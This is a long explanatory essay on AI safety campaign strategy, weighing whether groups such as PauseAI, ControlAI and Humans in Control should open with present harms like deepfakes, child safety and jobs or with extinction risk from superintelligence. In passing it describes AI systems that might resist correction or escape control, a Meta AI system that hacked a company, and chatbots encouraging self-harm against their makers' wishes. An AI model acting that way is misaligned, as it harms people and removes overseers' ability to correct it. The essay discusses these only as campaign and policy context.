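# Should AI safety campaigners lead with deepfakes, children and jobs, or with extinction?

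## The groups involved and the choice they face

Since 2023 several organisations have campaigned to stop companies building AI that could escape human control and kill everyone. Most of them want governments to halt the most advanced AI work, ideally by treaty. Campaigners disagree about how to win over the public and politicians. Some would begin with harm that people can already see, such as deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), chatbots that harm children, and job losses. Others would begin with extinction and say little about anything else.

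### A danger without victims

Extinction-focused groups exist mainly to prevent extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They start from a forecast about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of one such group, ControlAI, argues that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method to contain or control it, so everyone could die if anyone builds it, anywhere.

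Engineers train a modern AI system and then test the result, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system that ended up with goals its makers never intended, and that could out-plan them, might successfully resist correction. Campaigners call this possibility extinction risk, and they need not think it certain. PauseAI US, in its profile on the non-profit directory Idealist, puts the chance at 1 in 6, a figure it takes from surveys of AI researchers.

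Extinction is an awkward subject for a campaign. The harm lies in the future, so no bereaved parent can testify about it and no court can hear the case. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab compares the subject with climate change, since both concern "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". The remedy is also drastic, because it means stopping some of the world's richest companies, in several countries at once, before any disaster has proved the campaigners right.

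Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing and more or less believes it, but does nothing because none of her voters write to her about the subject. They say this happened in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position but asked for more public support. One MEP in a fundraising appeal is thin evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. They also argue that a politician suffers less for being wrong along with everyone else than for being wrong alone.

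Present harms, meaning damage that AI is already doing or is widely believed to be doing, have none of these disadvantages. They have victims, and often a minister or regulator is already responsible for dealing with them. The boundary between present harms and extinction risk has become less clear, though. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition from a general campaign group, opens with a Meta AI system that hacked a real company. The hack is both a present harm and a small instance of the loss of control that extinction-focused groups have been warning about.

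### The organisations

PauseAI is an international federation of mostly volunteer groups. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on a chat server, and Maxime Fournes now runs it. It has groups in more than 15 countries and, according to Fournes and da Rui, has spent less than $600,000 in total over three years. Its charter, which PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March, lets chapters run their own work if they keep to a common mission and message. The federation demands a pause in the development of more capable AI models, secured by a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a tool and say they would support a better one if it emerged.

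Joseph Miller leads PauseAI's UK chapter. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the chapter, whose annual budget can be as low as £100,000, with an open letter that 63 British politicians signed. A smaller volunteer chapter in Australia writes to and meets members of parliament.

Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, describes it in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* as a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs. By early September 2026 it and the international PauseAI had fallen out in public. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* and the discussion beneath it trace the break to what the international body regards as attacks on people's character by the American leadership. The quarrel was about manners and strategy towards AI company staff and their friends, and had little to do with whether to talk about deepfakes or extinction. The split matters here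 mainly because outsiders confuse the two groups, and one group's results or mistakes need not be evidence about the other.

ControlAI, a non-profit in Britain and the United States that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, concentrates on lawmakers. It reports having briefed more than 400 in four countries and counts over 125 British lawmakers as supporters. A very small number of people do much of this work. Ishual (2026), the group's lead in Canada, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having personally briefed over 135 members of the Canadian parliament since July 2025. These are the group's own figures for meetings and signatures, and they do not show how a supporter would vote on a ban. In its report on 2025, ControlAI promises to tell lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words", though it earlier campaigned against deepfakes.

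The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is best known for open letters. Its March 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and drew over 30,000 signatures. Its 2025 statement went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. More than 50,000 people had signed when the newsletter was published, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

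Humans in Control has organised volunteers in the United States since January 2026. It hopes to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential primaries, when candidates are still forming their positions and ordinary voters can question them in person. Its director, Jon Warnow, co-founded the climate group 350.org.

Other groups work on policy quietly with officials and seldom ask the public for anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, drafts proposals for governing advanced AI. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, brings lawmakers together with business leaders and engineers, and talks about keeping American leadership in AI while guarding against threats to national security. Transformer credits this approach with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute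 and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its act. Investors and executives in the industry have also put more than $100 million into a network of political action committees. That is a large part of why some people who once relied on quiet work now want a mass movement.

AI ethics groups are distinct from all of these. Their researchers and organisations focus on discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and corporate power in today's AI. Many know far more about present harms than the extinction-focused groups do, and some object that extinction campaigns use their causes or crowd them out. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) warn against dividing people into two opposing camps. They point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction is misleading because it implies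 that someone harmed by a biased system has no safety problem. They think the main disagreement is about whether anyone will be able to build AI that nobody can control. One side expects this to happen eventually, while the other considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Both sides worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable companies, so an alliance between them is conceivable.

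### Three choices that often pass for one

When campaigners argue about "leading with deepfakes", they are often arguing about different choices. One is how to frame the issue, meaning which aspect of it a message puts first. Another is which allies to work with, and in particular whether to join a big-tent coalition, an alliance of groups that share a demand or an opponent but have different reasons. The third is which law to demand, which could be anything from a ban on deepfakes to a treaty against superintelligence.

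A group can settle each of these separately. WeMove Europe leads with present harms (hacking, stolen information and innocent people in handcuffs), but the law it wants is close to PauseAI's. It asks the EU to work for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI until there is a global treaty. Humans in Control talks about employment, data centres, child safety and scams alongside loss of control, and its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement against AI that nobody can control. The Future of Life Institute took roughly the opposite approach in its 2025 statement, which gathered a very wide alliance behind a single demand, without a list of other grievances.

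The two PauseAI groups disagree more about allies than about the law. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that his group welcomes people who worry about AI for many reasons, as long as they accept its solution. Da Rui and Fournes also want supporters from across the political spectrum, but they avoid associating with general anti-AI feeling and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

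Separating the choices makes it easier to see which one an argument bears on. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects a popular movement to end up with "untractable or misguided proposals". If he is right, campaigners have a reason to be careful about allies and demands, but his prediction doesn't show whether a leaflet about children will bring in more volunteers than one about extinction. That depends on mobilisation, which means getting people to sign, write, march or vote, and a message can frighten many people without getting any of them to act.

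### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI still echoes it at the top of its website.
- November 2024: ControlAI began its briefings of lawmakers.
- February 2025: PauseAI coordinated protests in several countries around the AI summit in France.
- June 2025: PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over what it called broken safety commitments.
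- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute released its statement on superintelligence.
- February 2026: PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, and several groups with different concerns marched together in London.
- April 2026: someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described the questions that protest groups then faced.
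- June 2026: ControlAI made public its statement for Canadian parliamentarians, which over 40 of them had backed by late November.
- 8 September 2026: the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported a parallel effort in the United States.
- 11 September 2026: more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 former ministers among them, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government declined, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported.
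- 30 November 2026: Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records his call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in this dispute would accept more supporters if doing so had no downside. They disagree on four questions, the first of which is what moves people to act. Deepfakes and lost jobs are familiar, but that familiarity might leave people indifferent, while the threat of extinction might move them to act. Or people might find extinction too strange or too large to do anything about.

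If campaigning on present harms brings in more people, it matters whether those recruits' priorities later change. Someone who joins because a chatbot harmed a child may come to care about superintelligence after a few meetings, or may stay for years and care only about chatbots. Recruits who care only about chatbots make the group larger without adding to the support for a treaty.

Lawmakers may respond to different arguments than the people who join street protests. Some campaigners think politicians need to hear about a concrete, present problem before they will listen to anything about the future. ControlAI's meetings suggest that at least some will listen to the extinction argument directly, though they may still be far from legislating on it.

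The last question is what honesty requires, and polls can't settle it. A campaigner who fears extinction most, but talks to parents about deepfakes because they will listen, may be sincere about both. Campaigners disagree about whether she owes it to those parents to tell them that extinction is her main concern, and about how soon she should do so.

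## The case for opening with present harms

Most campaigners who want to open with present harms agree that superintelligence could kill everyone, but they think extinction is a bad way to start a conversation with somebody who has never considered it. They argue that politicians act on AI only when organised voters push them, and that years of warnings about extinction haven't produced that push. A child harmed by a chatbot does get people's attention. Some of those people will go on to learn about the larger danger, and the laws they win may later be extended to cover it.

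### Why pressure matters

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from an issue's salience, meaning how high voters rank it among the problems that worry them. Most people tell pollsters they favour strong rules on AI, but they rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Politicians can safely neglect an issue that ranks so low, which leaves lobbyists and officials to settle it among themselves. On AI, the best-funded lobbyists want fewer rules.

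Public campaigns have changed this before, for instance on civil rights and guns. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. Nobody knows how many groups tried and failed, so this count is of little use for estimating the odds of success, but it shows that organised groups sometimes win.

Warnings of extinction have had plenty of publicity but, the paper argues, little effect of this kind. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. They barely changed that November during the Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety hosted by the British government. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who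 had confided in a chatbot. Google Trends reports relative interest, not the number of searches, so "near zero" means small compared with the largest spike on the chart. The paper calls search data a limited guide to lasting mobilisation.

The claim that fear of extinction gets nowhere in politics is harder to defend now than it was in November 2025. Perrigo reported that bills to ban superintelligence have since appeared in Britain and the United States. But ControlAI won much of its parliamentary support by briefing lawmakers in person, without many voters behind it, and Stan found the British government unwilling to back a ban. Someone who wants to open with present harms can fairly reply that a campaign without voters can collect many signatures, but the prime minister can still refuse it at little political risk.

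### Three barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak public response with three findings from psychology.

People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down the message or reject it. Even close relatives of cancer patients find it hard to talk about dying. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, may catch people's attention but then make them want to think about something else. The paper adds that committed campaigners are poor judges of how others will react, because they are unusual in being able to hear such a message and keep working.

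People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every six months. After five years it has grown about a thousandfold, but somebody who pictures the same amount being added each time expects it to have grown elevenfold. Many warnings about superintelligence depend on exponential growth, because they involve AI that helps to build better AI. A listener who imagines constant increases instead will find the timetable absurd. The paper suggests that this limited the effect of *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, on people who don't already follow the subject.

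The remaining barrier is that listeners can't connect an AI takeover to their own lives. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people's nearest reference point is a film about killer robots, whereas a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it moved public opinion. The paper's explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is only partly convincing, because Americans under 38 had been born after the war and few older Americans had been bombed at home. Pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki seem to have been enough. If so, one well-documented incident of AI escaping control might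 help warnings about extinction move public opinion, as those pictures helped warnings about nuclear war.

The paper states that it infers all this from research on other subjects and has no experiment showing these effects at work on AI. The barriers also differ in how well they distinguish warnings about extinction from warnings about present harms. A teenager's suicide is a reminder of death too, and the public did not look away from it. Forecasts of mass unemployment often rest on the same fast growth as forecasts of superintelligence. The missing personal link therefore has to explain most of the difference.

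Disbelief may also explain much of why people ignore warnings about extinction. The same paper cites research in which both experts and the public rated catastrophe from AI as unlikely, and people can ignore something they think won't happen without any defence mechanism. The difference matters to campaigners because better evidence might persuade a sceptic but would do little for someone who can't bear the subject. In the paper's own test with 1,063 Americans, messages about extinction scored lowest, which fits either explanation.

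### A way in

If extinction feels too distant, a campaigner can begin with a harm that feels closer. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so one well-reported case can make a whole class of harm feel real. They also tend to see AI as part of a larger complaint about work, money and unaccountable companies, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, and many are already angry about that. The campaigner then only has to show that AI is connected to a worry people already have.

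Campaigners can then use a present harm to teach people the argument about superintelligence through something they already care about. Suppose a mother joins a campaign because a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself. She asks why the company didn't simply program it not to, and learns that no amount of testing has let engineers rule out bad behaviour. That leads naturally to the question of what happens when a system with the same defect is far more capable than the people supervising it.

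Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about social movements, urges campaigners to "tie the local to the global", for instance by linking wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings about extinction. The usual precedent is the climate movement, which tied traffic fumes to long-term warming. Transformer credits that link with making a global problem tangible.

Some present harms lead more directly to the argument about extinction than others, which advocates of this approach tend to overlook. A chatbot that encourages self-harm against its maker's wishes is a small failure of control, so it helps people understand how AI developers could lose control of more powerful systems. A deepfake usually comes from a system doing exactly what its user asked, so people learn about malicious users instead, and a ban on the tool looks like a complete answer. Job loss is even less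 relevant to control, because employers replace staff with AI when the AI works. Somebody who joins over redundancies has learned that AI is powerful and that companies will use it against her interests, but not why its makers might lose control of it. If campaigners choose their opening harm for what people learn from it as well as for how many people it stirs, children and chatbots look like a better choice than jobs.

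How many recruits actually make the journey is a question of fact, and the argument up to this point only shows that they could.

### Can a law widen?

Recruits help an extinction-focused group only if their pressure leads to laws that reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can. A government that wants to prevent suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release and independent audits, make companies liable for damage, and protect employees who report problems. These measures would also help against far more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate campaigns about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda, though they offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction. They also warn that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots before the public loses interest.

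Supporters of the approach cite the British case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in November 2017 after viewing material about self-harm and suicide on social media. Her father campaigned for better protection, and in September 2022 a coroner concluded that she had died from the "negative effects of online content" (Murphy, 2022, *Molly Russell*). The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, went far beyond self-harm. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, describes duties on social media platforms and search engines to act against terrorism, child abuse, drug and weapons offences, and extreme pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties with fines and can ask a court to block a service. Campaigners argue that one girl's death led to a general system for regulating the internet, and that AI regulation could develop in the same way.

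The dates don't support that version. The government announced in May 2018 that it would publish plans covering both illegal and harmful material online, according to IICSA, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse. Molly's father first publicly blamed social media eight months later, in January 2019, according to Press Gazette. The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), published that April, covered terrorism, child abuse, disinformation, gangs, self-harm and opioid sales, and proposed a legal duty of care and an independent regulator. In October 2022, three and a half years after the white paper, the coroner's report recommended that ministers consider an independent regulator, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

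So ministers designed the law to be broad from the start, rather than beginning with one case and extending it. JD Supra, a legal news site, named two immediate prompts for the 2019 plan: Molly's death and the livestreamed terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. The law also narrowed in one respect on its way through Parliament. The White Paper raised concerns about legal material that was harmful to adults, but the Act's central duties protect adults from illegal content and reserve the wider protection for children. The Russell family may well have kept the bill alive through several changes of government, which would be a real achievement, but that is different from widening it.

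Regulation did widen after the Act passed, and this is the stronger part of the analogy. In early 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, made sexualised fake images of women and children. The government then promised to make all chatbot providers obey the Act's rules on illegal content, as DW reported. The result, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), was a new statute in April that prepares to bring chatbots under those rules and gives companies 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) adds that the statute created offences aimed at AI tools for making such images, and that a second new law lets ministers restrict children's use of social media. Ofcom can also tighten its rules without going back to Parliament, and did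 so in November, according to its *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

All of these additions concern what users see or make. Extinction risk would need a different kind of rule, since a dangerous system could escape from a company's own computers before the public had used it. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by British MPs published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards for the most advanced AI. The missing safeguards include a statutory power for officials to examine models, safety evidence before release, reporting of serious incidents, controls on how companies train and use models internally, and a power to order a stop. Several of these are on Trippenbach's list of measures that might grow out of a campaign about chatbots and suicide, but three years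 after the Online Safety Act passed, the Act has not led to them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that still couldn't agree on which risks its AI rules should address.

The analogy also suggests that progress would be slow. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, nine years after the law was announced in May 2018. Even on its original subject, the law has shown little effect so far. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) describes a review of the first nine months of the child-safety duties, which is too short a period to judge the law. But ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030, in which case campaigners can't count on a decade of gradual amendment. Parliament improves online safety law by correcting failures after it sees them, which would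 be impossible after the human extinction that some groups warn about.

Public anger about chatbots could still make ministers more willing to regulate AI companies at all, and the Russell case supports this narrower hope. The case also gives campaigners a reason to get the measures they need for extinction risk into the first bill, since they can't rely on later governments to add them.

### Ordinary people, and people already harmed

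Celia Ford makes a related argument about who belongs to the movement in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer. She uses "normies" for everyone outside the small world of AI researchers and their friends. Ford describes a March protest outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. She argues that the AI safety field deliberately kept the public out for years, preferring private meetings and long technical posts. Industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled the gap.

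Besides plainer language, she wants campaigns to centre the people most affected, such as graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told her that campaigns should do this "because those are the people that are going to fight the hardest". McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms of a disease, which in his view is a set of billionaires with no guardrails. He thinks people who fear extinction have been fighting the same disease all along under another name.

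Ford asks her readers to imagine a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about the new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and the daughter wants to leave college and work in construction. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Ford that campaigners should seek out people with worries like these, and that ordinary residents should speak to their own communities. Sherman's own case also shows the hazards. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the work shut down. Ford responds to worries about violence by arguing that organised politics gives angry people something better to do.

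A reader commenting on Transformer objected that the essay confuses safety with governance. The reader accepted that AI may have damaged the job market, but considered unemployment a governance problem and saw no special reason for safety campaigns to represent the unemployed. The reader also argued that putting the most affected first makes no sense when the threat is extinction, which affects everyone to the greatest possible degree, and that loss of control does not result from job losses or concentrated power.

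The reader is right about that last point because, as already noted, AI takes jobs when it works as intended. But the rest of the objection misses McCoy's claim. He was predicting who will turn up, and a danger that falls equally on eight billion people gives no one in particular a reason to turn up first. Someone who has just lost her job is unlikely to care whether the movement calls unemployment a "safety" problem, which is partly a question of vocabulary.

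A second commenter argued that if campaigners gather grievances mainly from the left, AI will become one more left-wing cause and a right-wing American administration will have no reason to listen. The commenter thought both mass unemployment and extinction could alarm the populist right if campaigners described them in the right's own terms. Campaigning on present harms therefore doesn't have to divide people by party, but the choice of harms and speakers could easily make it partisan.

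### A different first sentence or different priorities

People who agree that a leaflet should open with children or jobs may have quite different goals. Sherman told Transformer that extinction is his main concern and that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Trippenbach and colleagues also judge their strategy partly by whether it leads to rules against catastrophe. They want to change how the leaflet opens, but they still care about the rest of it.

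AlgorithmWatch, which works on the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but concentrates on problems that exist now or will soon. It thinks the attention paid to superintelligence weakens the case for governing today's models. For campaigners who consider the chance of extinction negligible, deepfakes and biased software matter in their own right, not as a way to interest people in extinction.

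Suppose Parliament passed an excellent law against deepfakes next year and then did nothing more about AI. AlgorithmWatch could count that as progress on the kind of problem it exists to solve. Sherman would have won on a secondary issue and have no way back to his main one. McCoy is harder to place, because he regards unaccountable corporate power as the root of both problems and would presumably ask whether the law had weakened the companies. The two camps can hand out the same leaflet for months without confronting these differences, until a minister offers them the deepfake law on condition that they drop everything else.

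## The case for putting extinction first

Campaigners who want to lead with extinction mostly accept that deepfakes and lost jobs are real problems, but they doubt that a movement built on those issues could win laws strong enough to stop superintelligence. Some also think the public is more ready to hear about extinction than their cautious colleagues believe. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

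### Drastic laws need people who understand them

In February 2026 *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* announced a protest that PauseAI UK would hold with a group concerned mainly with present harms. Miller added that most people in AI safety favour such broad coalitions in theory. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear extinction from AI write, replied that they wouldn't generally endorse the idea. The reader believes the policies that would help substantially are drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and negotiating a pause with China. They think politicians will only consider such policies if they have a fairly accurate picture of the danger.

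Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar limit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, part of the online supplement to their book, and also want to ban some AI research. Nine of the chips they mean would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few households. The research ban and the pause would be a much greater burden, because companies and governments would have to abandon work in which they have invested huge sums.

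According to the LessWrong reader, an audience has to take in roughly this:

- AI models keep getting more capable.
- The companies really are aiming at superintelligence, and they plan to get there by having AI improve itself, which looks increasingly likely to work.
- Nobody has a reliable science of controlling such a system or shaping what it wants.
- Companies and countries are racing each other, so slowing down takes international agreement.

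Listeners tend not to take in these points. They hear "superintelligence" and picture a much better chatbot, and the reader has seen even AI company staff do this. People who picture that will want rules suited to a better chatbot. The reader considers a present harm "more of a distraction than a help" unless it leads back to alignment, the problem of getting an AI's aims to match what people want.

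The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a similar view of legislators. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI predicts that ordinary bargaining will reduce a bill meant to keep humanity alive to a useless compromise unless the people bargaining understand its purpose. ControlAI (2026) adds that this understanding has to last, since a government that joined a treaty without conviction might stop accepting its burdens once the country's politics or economy changed.

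The case for leading with extinction assumes that moderate laws would achieve little. The LessWrong reader acknowledges this, and would feel differently if campaigners already had a feasible policy that helped a lot and only lacked a coalition to pass it. People who expect safety tests and independent audits to reduce the risk considerably have less need for the public to understand superintelligence.

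The argument also assumes that people won't support a costly law for the wrong reasons, but they often do. A mother angry about chatbots might well vote for a pause. ControlAI's point about lasting commitment answers this better, because if a company offered her a chatbot that was safe for children, she would lose her reason to support the pause.

Time is a harder problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) points to a detailed plan for surviving advanced AI, published in July. The plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029, which leaves campaigners about three years to teach a four-part argument to enough people in both countries.

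PauseAI UK expects advances in AI to do much to convince people of the danger. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the population as a bell curve of how much evidence each person needs before worrying about superhuman AI. As the technology improves, it argues, more people will reach their threshold and look up a group already known for warning about future AI. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled very roughly every seven months. About 300 people marched in February 2026, half of them with another group that campaigns on present harms. One of PauseAI UK's scenarios for success ends with a million people marching in Westminster. At the same rate of growth, that would happen around the end of 2032, and a march at the end of 2029 would draw fewer than 30,000. The scenario relies on an AI disaster short of extinction to bring people out sooner.

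Campaigns about deepfakes don't escape this problem, since their recruits would still have all four points to learn.

### Plain speech

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear extinction often talk about a milder risk because they expect it to be better received, and that this expectation is often wrong. By courage he means saying what you believe the main problem is, which you can do politely and while cooperating on other matters. By this standard, someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone lacks courage if they tell a senator that AI might help terrorists make bioweapons, or if they say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention.

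Soares's examples of tame subjects mostly concern weapons and company paperwork. The book's supplement extends the argument to job losses and data centres' water use. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* calls such substitutes "too clever by half" and warns that people are good at noticing when someone is playing games. Soares adds that a substitute uses up meeting time and leaves the listener unsure what the campaigner wants. It can also make an opponent of someone who agrees about extinction but dislikes the smaller proposal.

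Soares's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name extinction and ask for much stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares, however, noticed that national politicians who opposed AI regulation were talking about competition with China and about rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. He thinks they saw an ordinary industry facing ordinary red tape, and that a request for annual reports does little to suggest that the people making it expect everyone to die. He admits that the episode fits both his explanation and his friend's.

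Soares has better evidence from private conversations and from early readers of the book. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest claim any of them made was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Of seven national security professionals whom Soares and Yudkowsky asked to endorse the book, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private wouldn't do so in public.

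The official at the dinner already feared superintelligence, so the story shows how euphemism wastes a meeting with someone who agrees. It is weak evidence on whether blunt talk persuades skeptics. Praising a book is also much easier than voting to close part of an industry.

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter named Buck asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger SB 1047, since the AI companies and investors lobbying against it surely wouldn't have. Buck thinks Washington has become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt campaigners had brought about much of the progress since then. Later events fit both accounts, because AI improved a great deal and campaigners also became blunter. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described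 how people outside the AI companies increasingly heard warnings of extinction as a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave its next aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Axios also reported that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

Soares's theory is difficult to test because he doesn't count a warning as a fair trial if the speaker seemed ashamed of it. It is reasonable to advise speakers not to seem ashamed, but this exception lets him explain almost any failure.

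Campaigners who say plainly what they believe won't all give the same message. One commenter, reasoning from a risk of about 25%, couldn't honestly just call for AI development to stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things much worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but badly wrong about what would follow.

### The pull of respectability

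Many organisations worried about extinction long avoided blunt warnings about it, which is odd if such warnings work. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers, blames a habit of always finding something more respectable to do. In his account, a worried investor can fund Anthropic, a worried engineer can join an AI company's safety team, and a worried policy expert can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. Each can defend the choice while avoiding an awkward conversation, and perhaps a quarrel with friends who work at AI companies. Alfour thinks politicians and the public are hearing about extinction ten years late as a result.

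Alfour divides campaigning into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and helping them to act. Other organisations treat persuasion as the hard part, so they worry about the Overton window, the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss. ControlAI mostly skips persuasion. Alfour finds that most lawmakers haven't heard the argument, and that once they have, they care because they don't want to die. Experts had told him that he couldn't talk to politicians about extinction and should stick to "current issues". ControlAI's list of parliamentary supporters suggests that this advice was at least too pessimistic.

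A commenter objected that signing a statement asks little of a politician. Attention and information may be enough to get a signature, the commenter argued, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money needs politicians who accept the whole worldview behind it. The LessWrong reader who answered Miller would probably agree, having found the danger hard to explain even to people at AI companies, whereas Alfour finds it easy to explain. Both could be right if most people readily care about staying alive but struggle to imagine a superintelligence. A lawmaker could then sincerely support ControlAI and still give way when companies told her that a ban was unnecessary.

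Alfour is less convincing about motives. Another commenter defended people who test models or support government safety institutes, and thought it far from settled that their work achieves less than ControlAI's. The commenter had found a speech on superintelligence by one of ControlAI's parliamentary supporters, and much of it was about experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models.

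Besides respectability, people had another reason for keeping quiet. According to Transformer, some in the field feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. They had a point, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

Alfour competes for money with the projects he criticises. He also asks readers who object to consider why their objections came to mind first, but he could ask this just as easily about a good objection as a bad one.

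### One cause at a time

A campaigner can warn clearly about extinction and still weaken the message by talking about too many other things. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) opens with the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people begin to wonder whether the asteroid is a real threat.

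The essay acknowledges that AI safety is political, since it involves treaties and limits on computing power. The essay objects to "hobby politics", meaning opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East that do nothing to prevent extinction. Each of these opinions puts off people who disagree with it and makes them trust the whole movement less.

The essay cites climate change as a warning. Few causes had broader appeal, yet it became partisan in the United States. Fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting it as left-wing, the proposed remedies resembled policies the left already wanted, and activists took positions on the other issues of the day. Sceptical Republicans concluded that supporting climate action meant accepting the rest of a left-wing agenda. To avoid the same outcome, the author wants AI safety organisations to stay non-partisan, their public figures to keep their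 views on other causes to themselves, and everyone to build alliances in both parties.

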